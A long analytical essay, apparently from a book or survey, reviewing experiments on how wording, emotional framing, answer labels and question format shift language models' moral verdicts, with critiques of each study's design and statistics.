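In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues list ways that writers of test cases identify the morally relevant details for the reader in advance. These writers leave out background clutter and striking but irrelevant details, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and finish with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that anything a short text mentions is there for a reason.

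Their two experiments tested the effect of giving less help in the writing of a case. In the first, six models and a group of non-experts answered questions about 12 cases from published research. In the second, they answered the same questions about 12 new cases, which GPT-4o had edited to remove loaded language and mix the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Nearly 600 people in each experiment compared pairs of answers and said, for instance, which one better identified the morally important features.

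From these comparisons, Kilov and colleagues estimated a score β for each model, with the non-experts fixed at zero. The probability that a model's answer beats the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

For identifying important features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer fell from about 53 per cent on the published cases to 41 per cent on the new ones (scores of 0.14 and −0.35). DeepSeek V3's chance fell from 54 to 47 per cent. GPT-4o won about 58 per cent of the time on the published cases, but its answers on the new ones were not significantly better or worse than the human ones.

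Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. Two models clearly show it, but its size is moderate, and hiding the relevant features may not be the cause. The second experiment also used different stories, different human answers and different raters, most of whom lived in Britain rather than North America. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data. To isolate the effect of hiding the relevant features, researchers need to present the same case with and without distracting details, as some of this team did in a later study.

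The weakness also did not clearly affect the final judgments. Raters compared how well the answers combined reasons into a moral conclusion, and no model differed significantly from the non-experts on the new cases. These ratings measured quality, so they don't show whether any verdict would have changed if the features had been easier to find.

### Abstract arguments are not abstract cases

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had six models rate moral dilemmas alone, then had two or three copies of the same model discuss each dilemma for several rounds. They also scored how concrete the words in the models' arguments were. After discussion, the models rated it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of many. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect.

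Research on people suggests that abstract language, among other features, might accompany such a shift. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports that neither abstraction nor the other textual features it measured, such as emotionality, explained the shift in the models.

This finding concerns the models' arguments, not the cases they read. A model could read a vivid story about a man on a footbridge and reply with an abstract argument about the greater good. The lack of a clear link is therefore weak evidence of how the models would have judged more abstract versions of the same dilemmas. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a model may use general principles to justify a harm it has already accepted.

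### Philosophical wording is more than abstraction

In the grid of Tom's broken promise, the philosophical versions are as general as the abstract ones, so comparing those two rows shows the effect of academic vocabulary. The philosophical and concrete rows differ in both vocabulary and abstraction, so comparing them mixes the two effects. Academic vocabulary can also describe a particular event: "Tom had a promissory obligation to Maria. On Saturday he forwent performance in order to attend a football match, and the promisee carried the burden alone." An experiment that included this version could measure the two effects separately.

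Academic words can change how well a reader understands a case. Nichols and Knobe described determinism without technical language to help students follow the question. Understanding is probably less of a problem for language models, which are trained on a great deal of philosophy, but that training may influence them in other ways. "Promissory obligation" appears mostly in texts that argue about when promises bind, so it might lead a model to look for exceptions that it would not consider in a story about moving furniture. It might equally lead the model to treat the duty as more serious, because the phrase contains the word "obligation".

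Philosophical problems also often name a theory. If a prompt asks what a Kantian should think of Tom, a model can answer correctly without giving any verdict of its own. The effect is less obvious when the prompt only mentions that utilitarians and Kantians disagree about promises. The mention may change which considerations the model weighs, or lead it to give a balanced answer instead of a firm one.

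Some researchers deliberately name moral theories in their prompts to test whether models can adopt different moral outlooks on request. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that 13 tested this ability, which they call steerability. A model that changes its verdict when asked to reason as a utilitarian has followed an instruction, so an experimenter who wants to test vocabulary alone should leave the names of theories out of the philosophical version or add them to every version.

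The trolley problem is a textbook case from philosophy, but it is also a concrete story about a particular trolley and particular workmen. It differs from Tom's case in being famous. A model has probably seen it many times in training, along with the standard verdicts and objections, and may repeat a familiar answer without working through the facts.

If a model gives steady verdicts on trolley problems and unsteady ones on quarrels between friends, the cause may be its familiarity with trolley problems rather than the level of abstraction. Snoswell and colleagues found that 37 of the 69 evaluations used artificial dilemmas, a category that includes trolley problems, and that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training.

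An experimenter could test whether verdicts on the trolley case are stable because the case is famous by disguising it. She could replace the trolley with a leaking gas pipe that will kill five people unless someone diverts the gas into a room where it will kill one, and keep everything else as similar as possible. If verdicts vary more with wording on the disguised case than on the original, the original's stability may be due to its fame. Readers would still need to confirm that the two cases are morally alike, since gas spreading through a building may seem less certain to kill than a trolley on a track.

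## Do sympathetic, neutral and hostile versions get different verdicts?

Nichols and Knobe compared a rapist with a tax cheat, so the cases differed in the act as well as in the emotion it aroused. Testing the effect of emotion alone requires keeping the act fixed and changing only the emotion. Psychologists have done this by changing the mood of the person judging, while language model researchers have added emotion to the text.

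### Disgust that has nothing to do with the case

According to affect-as-information theory, people treat their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. Someone sitting in a room that smells of rotting food while reading about Tom may mistake her disgust at the smell for disgust at him, and condemn him more harshly.

Disgust suits such experiments better than anger because a bad smell can disgust people without making them think somebody has done wrong, a thought that usually accompanies anger. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust before or during a moral judgment task. The average effect was very small (d = 0.11), enough to shift an even split of opinion to about 54 to 46. It disappeared (d = −0.01) when they adjusted for weak results that probably went unpublished. They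 add that 0.11 is an upper limit because of flaws common to these studies.

A later analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reports a much larger effect of 0.40 on a nearly identical scale. But 49 of its 101 studies were correlational, and many of the pooled studies measured how easily people are disgusted in general. Easily disgusted people may judge harshly for other reasons, such as their politics. The analysis also left out unpublished work and counted outcomes such as religiosity alongside moral verdicts. Its figure is therefore weak evidence against Landy and Goodwin's conclusion about passing disgust.

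In the research on models, the emotion belongs to somebody in the story, so it can be relevant to the case. Tom's remorse, for example, might affect a verdict on him, whereas a bad smell should make no difference.

### Adding an emotion to a sentence

Saim and Jiang, whose study dates from April 2026, named the emotion of the person telling the story. Their main material was 4,678 one-sentence situations from r/AmItheAsshole, chosen because people disagree about them. One narrator, for example, disowned their foster parents for pressing the couple to have children. The experiment had four steps:

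1. GPT-5.1 read each situation and picked one positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and one negative emotion (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). The prompt asked for emotions that the narrator could plausibly feel and that would create a strong moral contrast.
2. GPT-5.1 inserted each emotion with one of four templates: "Feeling [emotion]", "Out of [emotion]", "In my [emotion]", or an adverb such as "proudly".
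3. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 itself, rated the original and the two new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).
4. Saim and Jiang subtracted the original's rating from each new version's rating, so a positive result means that the emotion made the act seem more acceptable.

The "Out of" template gives a motive as well as setting a mood. Many people would judge "Out of love, I cut my daughter off from the internet" differently if the parent did it out of anger. Separate results for each template would show how much of the effect came from motives.

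Each model saw all three versions in one prompt, which could have made the shifts larger or smaller. It was asked to rate the versions independently, but also to consider how much the added emotions changed the act's acceptability and to compare each emotional version with the original. These instructions encourage the model to find a difference, and it might give all three versions the same rating if it saw them in separate prompts. But seeing them together also makes it obvious that the act is the same, which could make the shifts smaller.

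### Which models followed the pattern?

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make acts more acceptable to models and negative emotions make them less acceptable. Four of the seven models show both effects.

*Average change in acceptability on the seven-point scale, from Saim and Jiang*

| Model | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Positive, without relief | Negative, without remorse |
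|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +1.24 | −1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +1.24 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.90 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +1.01 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.60 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.23 | −0.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 |

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B rated acts slightly higher when the narrator had a negative emotion, and Gemini-3-Flash rated them slightly lower when the narrator had a positive one. Remorse and relief account for most of these exceptions. Remorse raised ratings in most models even though it is unpleasant. Relief tended to lower them, perhaps because a relieved narrator seems to have had something to worry about.

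Without those two emotions, all seven models fit the pattern, though two of the averages are practically zero. Leaving out the emotions that go against a pattern is bound to strengthen it, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The exceptions are more informative, because they suggest that the models' ratings depend at least partly on what an emotion implies about the narrator, not just on whether it is pleasant. Anger and remorse both feel bad, but an angry narrator may stand by the act while a remorseful one regrets it.

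Comparisons between particular emotions need some care, though. GPT-5.1 chose emotions to suit each situation, so anger and remorse may have been paired with different kinds of acts. Adding every emotion to every situation, including the implausible combinations, could avoid this problem.

The table also partly supports Saim and Jiang's claim that more capable models react less. Llama-3.3-70B reacted about half as much as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to positive emotions, but almost as much to negative ones. GPT-5.1 was among the steadiest models, possibly in part because it also wrote the versions. It had picked emotions it judged plausible for each narrator, so the added word may have contributed little beyond what it would have inferred anyway. But Gemini-3-Flash wrote none of the versions and had similarly small average shifts, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A simple check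 would be to have a second model write another set of versions.

### Did the same emotion have the same effect on every act?

Emotion shifted ratings by very different amounts across situations, whereas an additive effect would shift them all equally. Negative emotions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by 0.52 points on average, but the shifts had a standard deviation of 2.29 points, and more than a fifth of the ratings moved by at least three points. Even GPT-5.1's shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, several times their average.

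Some of this variation comes from pooling different emotions. If remorse raises ratings and anger lowers them, the shifts will vary even if each emotion has the same effect on every act. Chance adds more variation, as does the limited room for ratings to move near the ends of the scale. Comparing the spread of shifts within a single emotion with the spread between repeated ratings of the same text would give much better evidence that an emotion's effect depends on the act.

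Saim and Jiang take the several clusters in the shifts as a sign that emotions interact with features of the situation. But ratings on a seven-point scale are normally whole numbers, so the differences between them are too. A smooth curve drawn through such data will often have several peaks, whatever caused the shifts.

Positive emotions also raised ratings of situations on which most people agree, by 1.18 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.13 for Qwen-3-30B. These increases were larger than those for disputed situations. This is consistent with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, in which undecided cases flipped most, because a rating can move a whole point without crossing the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

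### What the figure of 20 per cent counts

Saim and Jiang write that emotions reversed binary moral judgments in up to 20 per cent of cases. This figure counts contrast flips, in which reasonable and unreasonable claims swap places, not individual verdicts that changed from acceptable to unacceptable or back.

These rates come from the paper's second dataset, which has 1,008 claims about what the narrator deserves. The claims form 252 groups of four, such as the group about expecting one's boyfriend to pay for dinner, and every claim in a group got the same emotions. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 20 per cent under negative emotions, or about 50 groups. Qwen-3-8B had 18 per cent under positive emotions and 19 per cent under negative ones, and GPT-OSS-20B had 14 and 16 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B had 7 per cent under both, and the other three models had 3 or 4 per cent.

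This result bears more directly on separability than the average shifts do, because it concerns the order of cases. However, the definition is broad enough to count any change in the sign of the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims, even if the model first ranked them the wrong way round and ranked them correctly once the emotion was added. Taken literally, it also includes groups whose gap closed to exactly zero.

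Saim and Jiang set no minimum for the original gap, and they don't report how often the order would change if a model rated the same claims again. Chance might explain a rate of 3 per cent, which is only about eight groups. It is less likely to explain 50 groups, but only repeated ratings from Llama-3.1-8B could rule it out.

Some reversals may also be sensible. Suppose a woman feels remorse and expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner. If her reason is that she cheated on him, the remorse makes her seem a little less shameless. If her reason is their anniversary, the remorse suggests that she has done something she isn't mentioning. A reader could therefore raise their rating of the unreasonable claim and lower their rating of the reasonable one.

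The other measure, contrast collapse, is less useful. Between 18 and 58 per cent of gaps narrowed, depending on the model and the type of emotion, but random changes in the ratings would also narrow a large share. Negative emotions also lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, and Saim and Jiang infer that these emotions undermine justified claims more than they increase condemnation of unjustified ones. But unreasonable claims start closer to the bottom of the scale, so their ratings have less room to fall.

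Compassion raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.47 points but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.48, so any correction for a narrator's emotion would have to be different for each model.

### Do people react differently from models?

Saim and Jiang also had four people rate 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. The average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 for the versions with a positive emotion and 4.07 for those with a negative one. Because negative emotions did not lower the average, Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' systematic shifts, and call this difference an alignment gap.

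Four people are too few to establish this. Negative emotions changed their average ratings by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. If the four were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average person's shift would be about −0.5 to +1.0 for negative emotions and about −0.2 to +0.6 for positive ones. The shifts for GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B fall inside these ranges, so the data give no reason to think these models differ from people in this respect.

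The four smaller models each fall outside at least one range, though Qwen-3-30B only barely does. These models may well differ from people, although their averages cover thousands of situations that the four people never saw. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B also resemble the human average in that both kinds of emotion raised their ratings.

People and models agreed most about remorse and less about anger. Anger consistently lowered the models' ratings, while its effect on the four people's ratings ranged from a drop of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6.

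### Suffering as a reason to break a rule

Sauter and Schirmer (March 2026) varied a different kind of valence, how vividly a victim's suffering is described. They asked 22 models to choose between two acts, one of which broke a moral rule such as "Do not kill". In 138 dilemmas, they used GPT-4o to add a vivid description of suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as hostages' screams in a dilemma about a gang leader.

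They measured the effect as

shift = p(rule-breaking act | emotional version) − p(rule-breaking act | original version),

where p is the probability that the model chooses that act. They estimated each probability from 60 answers, using three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model kills the gang leader in 12 of 60 answers to the original and in 18 of 60 when the screams are added. The shift is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

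This design avoids two weaknesses of the experiment with narrators' emotions. The model received each version in a separate session, so nothing prompted it to compare them, and averaging reduced the influence of chance and of any one way of asking.

Sauter and Schirmer also tested two changes without added emotion. One spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, and the other made the people who would benefit relatives or friends. Across all three changes, most models shifted by an average of 5 to 15 points towards breaking the rule. On the dilemmas that had a version for each change, vivid suffering moved Meta's models by an average of 4 points and OpenAI's by 8.

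Sauter and Schirmer ran most models with extended reasoning off, but turning it on made little difference in the two models they tested. Vivid descriptions of suffering shifted GPT-5.1's judgments by 3.7 points without reasoning and 3.1 with it, and Qwen3-8B's by 6.8 and 6.3.

Qwen3-8B reacted most to narrators' emotions, but its reaction to suffering was about average. Larger models reacted less than smaller ones to narrators' emotions but more to suffering. When suffering was made vivid, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) shifted by 4.6 points on average, while the larger open models shifted by 9.2. The larger group had only four models, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a model's "emotional sensitivity" as one trait. Larger models may be better at distinguishing suffering that an act would relieve from a mood that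 merely accompanies the act. GPT-5.1 doesn't clearly fit that explanation, since it reacted little to either.

### Is it the suffering or the vivid description?

The emotional versions were on average about 12 words longer than the originals, and the extra words always supported breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the shift could come from discussing one side of the dilemma at greater length.

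The added words also mix vividness with information. Most readers would guess that hostages are frightened, so the screams may add little information. In other dilemmas, the added sentence may be the first sign that anyone is in pain. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell the model plainly that the hostages are terrified and begging for help, then compare its verdict with the one it gives when the screams are described. If the verdicts still differed, that would be much better evidence that vividness itself matters.

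The effect varied greatly between dilemmas. In one, the model must decide whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the description mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety, some GPT-4-series and Claude models switched completely from one choice to the other. In dilemmas about assisted death, emphasising a patient's agony changed people's choices but not those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that safety training keeps those answers from changing.

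This pattern could come from an interaction between emotion and content, or from emotional wording that shifts every judgment equally but changes the model's choice only in dilemmas where it was already close to switching. Pairs of cases like Tom's trips to the match and the hospital would be more useful, because an experimenter could check whether vivid suffering reverses how the model ranks them.

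The dilemmas also provide little evidence about ordinary broken promises, because only three of the 138 emotional versions concern the rule against breaking promises, while 67 concern killing or breaking the law.

### Why did people shift in one study and not the other?

Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. On average, 57 per cent chose to break the rule in the original version and 67 per cent in the emotional one, a shift of 10.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 18). Saim and Jiang's four annotators showed no consistent reaction to narrators' emotions.

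These results are compatible, mainly because the emotions played different roles. Suffering that an act would relieve is a reason to do the act, so it should shift most people's judgments in the same direction. Readers may disagree about whether a narrator's fear or sadness counts for or against the narrator. The negative emotions also included both anger and remorse, whose effects could cancel out in an average.

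Each survey participant also saw only one version of a dilemma and could not compare it with another, while the four annotators rated all three versions of each situation, so they could notice that the act was the same and adjust their ratings. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which probably gave emotion more influence. With only four annotators, the other study could easily have missed a shift that most people share.

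The survey offers only weak evidence on whether models react to the same dilemmas as people do. Sauter and Schirmer ranked the 20 dilemmas by how far they moved people and by how far they moved each model, then correlated the rankings. For vivid suffering, the correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to be about 0.45 to be unlikely by chance, and only two of the 22 models reached that level. However, only about 33 people would have seen each version of a dilemma if the survey divided them evenly, so the human ranking is imprecise, and even a model that reacted just as people do might show a weak correlation.

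### The stolen car at the toll booth

A model might also react to how morally serious a whole story sounds, regardless of which person or act the question is about. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues make a similar claim in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (August 2026). They asked people and seven models to judge 500 cases and give reasons for their judgments.

The evidence comes from cases in which someone gives an excuse for not fulfilling a duty. In one, a driver asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth says no, because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people who judged it classified it as irrelevant to the duty, while every model classified it as morally wrong.

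Across all the cases about excuses, people's most common classification was "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent. The models' most common was "morally wrong", at 57.0 per cent for the three commercial models and 55.8 per cent for the four open ones. Machidon and colleagues conclude that people tend to consider how the excuse relates to the duty, while models more often respond to "the moral charge of the scenario as a whole".

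The difference in classifications is clear, but this explanation is less certain. Stealing a car is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll, but judges could choose only one main classification. People often disagreed with each other too. Two people chose the same main classification 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a person and a model.

Another example fits the explanation poorly. Someone says they don't need to walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. Several models classified this excuse as morally wrong, although the story contains little moral charge. The models may use "morally wrong" as a general label for a bad excuse. If so, they should choose it about as often for dull excuses as for shocking ones.

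The study also doesn't show that moral charge changes verdicts. The commercial models matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 94 per cent of the cases about excuses, but Machidon and colleagues did not vary the emotional tone of any case. A better test would put the same good excuse in a neutral story and a shocking one. Suppose the driver says he doesn't have to pay cash because the car he stole has a prepaid toll pass. The theft is wrong, but the pass is a valid reason not to pay cash. If a model accepted the excuse when the car was borrowed and rejected it when the car was stolen, the moral charge of the story would have changed its verdict on whether he has to pay cash.

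In the cases about excuses, people cited keeping promises more often than any other moral principle, in 26.9 per cent of their choices. Models cited it much less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice, so a model might condemn Tom mainly for hurting Maria or treating her with disrespect. Because words such as "dumped" and "drag" emphasise the hurt and disrespect, such a model could be more sensitive to hostile wording than a judge who cares mostly about the promise. The study did not vary the wording, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

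### Testing the writer's tone

The columns of Tom's grid vary the writer's stance towards the person being judged. None of these three studies does that, so their results can't simply be extended to the grid. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva came closer when they added persuasive lines to Reddit posts, but there the writer was also the person being judged.

A direct test could use both of Tom's broken promises, the one for the football match and the one for the injured neighbour. A writer would describe each in sympathetic, neutral and hostile words, without help from the model being tested, and would state in every version whether Tom was sorry. The model would then rate each version many times, always in a separate prompt. The results would show whether hostile wording lowers both ratings by the same amount or reverses their order.

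The experimenter could also direct the hostility at Maria. The neutral story might end with Maria "moving her furniture alone", and the hostile one with Maria "having to shift her own junk". A model that adopts the writer's opinions should then judge Tom more leniently, whereas one that reacts to the story's overall unpleasant tone should judge him more harshly.

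## Does a changed answer show a changed moral judgement?

Suppose an experimenter asks whether Tom's act was acceptable, and a model answers "yes" to the neutral story and "no" to the hostile one. The hostile words may have made the model judge Tom more harshly, but the changed answer alone doesn't show this. Answers also depend on the elicitation format: the wording of the question, the labels, the order of the options and whether the model gives its reasons before its answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the format altered more than a fifth of verdicts on unedited posts.

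### What "no" can mean

A model might answer "no" to the question "Do you approve of what Tom did? Answer yes or no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang of Princeton University points out that the model could be drawn to the verdict against Tom, to the word "no", or to the option printed second, and that a single question can't show which.

Huang's remedy is to ask the question in opposite ways and compare the answers. Let p₊ be the probability that a model sides with Tom when "yes" is the answer that does so ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" is ("Do you oppose?"). Then

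z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against Tom) to +1 (always for him), and b estimates its tendency to say "yes" or "no" whichever question it is asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says "yes" to each question 20 per cent of the time. Then p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.8, so z is 0 and b is −0.6. The model only tends to say "no", though its answers to the first question alone would suggest that it condemns Tom, and its answers to the second that it supports him. If it instead said "yes" to "Do you oppose?" 80 per cent of the time, z would be −0.6 and b would be 0, and the model would be against Tom.

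Listing "no" first in half the prompts distinguishes a model's bias towards a word from its bias towards the option listed first. It doesn't distinguish a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards the affirmative answer, because "yes" always affirms what the question proposes. Huang therefore also used neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer and which came first. Huang calls any remaining bias towards the affirmative answer, whatever the question proposes, "verdict attachment".

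The experiment covered twenty well-known dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 reasoning configurations, with 1.35 million trials. These three configurations show how different the results can be:

*Pulls on a scale from −1 to +1, from Huang. Negative values mean a pull towards "no", the second option or the negative verdict*

| Model, with reasoning off | Yes/no contrast, "yes" printed first | Part due to position | Part due to word | Verdict attachment with A and B |
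|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | about −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's large contrast looks like a reaction to the word "no" and its position, as Huang concludes. A judge who neither approves nor opposes could reasonably answer "no" to both questions, but would also choose the negative answer when it is labelled A or B, and Sonnet 4.5 did not.

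GPT-5.6 Luna has the opposite problem. It would pass a check that only reversed the question and the order of the options, but with neutral labels it showed a strong pull towards the affirmative. On a dilemma where its stance was evenly balanced, a pull of 0.42 would mean choosing the affirmative about 71 per cent of the time, whether or not the question was reversed. Either an equal pull towards the word "no" cancels this pull in yes/no questions, or the pull towards the affirmative appears only with other labels. It appeared with every alternative set of labels that Huang fully crossed for this model.

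### What graded ratings recover

Huang estimated each model's stance without a yes/no question by asking it to rate both courses of action in a dilemma. The 24 rating forms varied the scale, its direction, the wording and whether the model rated acceptability or its opposite. The stance, θ, is the average acceptability of one course minus that of the other, and ranges from −1 to +1. For a given configuration, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, far less than the largest pulls in the table.

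Huang also let models state a decision in their own words, and had other models classify it. Judges from two model families classified 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 answers as committing to one course of action. When both judges identified a commitment, their classifications of its direction always matched. Across dilemmas, the decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings, and the balanced yes/no answers correlated with the ratings equally well.

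This is good evidence that models have a fairly stable stance on these dilemmas, and that a badly designed question can hide it. It doesn't show that the stance stays the same when a story is told differently, because Huang never changed the stories. The dilemmas are also well known, so the models may have learned standard answers to them.

### How a question can magnify a real shift

If every version of Tom's story comes with the same question, a pull towards "no" cannot by itself create a difference between them. It can make a real difference look much larger or smaller, though. Huang models the probability of siding with a course of action as

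p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance does. A small s means that the model's answers switch abruptly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile wording lowers a model's stance on Tom from 0.3 to 0.1, that s is 0.1, and that the model has a pull of 0.2 towards "yes". If the question is "Do you approve?", the share of answers siding with Tom falls from 99 to 95 per cent. If it is "Do you oppose?", the share falls from 73 to 27 per cent. The framing effect would seem negligible with the first question and enormous with the second, though the model's stance moved by the same amount. Averaging the two questions gives a drop of 25 percentage points, close to the 22 expected without the pull.

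By the same formula, the same shift in stance changes the answers a lot near the tipping point and hardly at all in a clear case. This uneven effect could be mistaken for an interaction between content and presentation, but the shift could not reverse the order of two cases asked about in the same way.

A model with steady answers may be robust, or it may have been tested on cases it finds easy. Huang's results include an example of each. Words and positions had almost no pull on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off, even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis lay near its tipping point. Gemini 3 Flash had an equally flat average, but only three dilemmas lay near its tipping point, and the fitted pulls of word and position were large and in opposite directions.

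Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's contrast by 0.70, but GPT-5.6 Luna's contrast stayed at about −0.08 while Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Asking a model to reason more doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no measurable reasoning on 99 per cent of calls.

### The same sentence with a different "yes"

Sometimes the model's judgment does not change, but the experimenter misreads it. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on as many as 105 short moral stories in six languages. Some questions were negative, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The researchers interpreted each reply to these questions in two ways, by its opening "yes" or "no" and by the whole sentence.

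The opening word of the reply conflicted with the sentence that followed in 31.3 per cent of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3 per cent for plain ones. A person who answers "yes" to "Do you not agree?" may mean either that they agree or that they don't, and models also differ in how they use the word. The usual scoring rule treats "yes" as affirming the verb in the question. That rule fitted only 22 per cent of usable replies to English questions beginning "Do you not agree" or "Do you not oppose", but 99 per cent of replies to "Don't you think".

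The sentences were much steadier. Story ratings derived from them had a median correlation of 0.94 with ratings from replies in which the models could write any sentence. Ratings derived from the opening words of the same replies correlated at only 0.67 with the sentence-based ratings.

Plain questions caused a smaller problem, a tendency to answer "no". When asked whether an act was wrong, models said yes about 22 percentage points less often than their answers to the opposite question implied. This tendency appeared in every combination of model and language. Huang and colleagues recommend reading the sentence, or offering complete statements as options and balancing their wording and order.

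Claude Sonnet 5, one of the eight models, judged the sentences, and it might interpret them in the same ways as the others. However, native readers agreed with it on 95.5 per cent of 400 replies in four languages. The correlations also mainly reflect the models' agreement that some acts are clearly worse than others, so a change in the verdict on a single story could go undetected.

### Case 1, Case 2, (A) and (B)

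Changing the labels on the answer options can reverse a model's apparent moral preferences. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models similar choices and found that most, like people, favored saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the study with Llama 2 7B and got nearly the same result. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

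The original set of scenarios was partly responsible, because Case 1 spared the larger group in 75 per cent of the scenarios about group size and the pets in 75 per cent of those about species. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour saving more lives and to prefer pets to people, even if it ignored who would die.

Oh and Demberg balanced the cases and tried 16 versions of the prompt, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6 per cent of cases, and Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3 per cent. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, and requiring all 16 answers to match exaggerates modest instability. The average change from the original prompt, which is easier to interpret, was 16 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B with the original labels and 25 per cent with letters as labels.

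Mistral 7B's results show why an experimenter has to vary labels and order separately. Swapping the labels while leaving the two groups in place changed 10 per cent of its choices, whereas swapping the groups changed 78 per cent. This pattern fits a preference for one position on the page better than the preference for a label that Oh and Demberg describe.

They conclude that the models lack the capacity for reliable moral reasoning in these dilemmas, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Once the cases were balanced, the larger models still showed several consistent preferences, and Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. Models were also highly accurate when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. These results suggest that format matters most where a model's preferences are weak. All the models date from 2024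 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

### A refusal counted as a moral view

A model may also give no verdict at all, and researchers can mistake that for a moral position. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, was much more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, that is, more inclined to favour the best overall result. Himmelreich repeated the study in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini.

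In Himmelreich's test of different prompts, the original prompt mentioned the Trolley Problem by name and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered "yes" in 14 per cent of runs and "no" in 17 per cent, refused in 21 per cent, and gave no clear answer in 48 per cent. When the question was "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it answered "yes" in 99 per cent. The reasoning models answered "yes" at least 86 per cent of the time whatever the prompt, and so did GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model.

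Himmelreich concludes that "Should I" triggered safety refusals that hid GPT-4o's utilitarian leaning. Refusals and evasions do account for most of the missing "yes" answers, but the rest of the gap involved a change of verdict, since only 45 per cent of the clear answers to the original prompt were "yes". And when Himmelreich kept "Should I" but described the trolley case in full, GPT-4o said "yes" every time. "Should I" therefore seems to have reduced the number of "yes" answers only when the prompt named the problem instead of describing it.

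"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are also different moral questions, since an act can be permissible without being advisable. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o-mini almost never advised pushing the man but called it permissible 92 per cent of the time. A person could hold both views. But GPT-4o-mini's answers are weak evidence that it distinguished the two questions, because it kept answering "yes" to the trolley question even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

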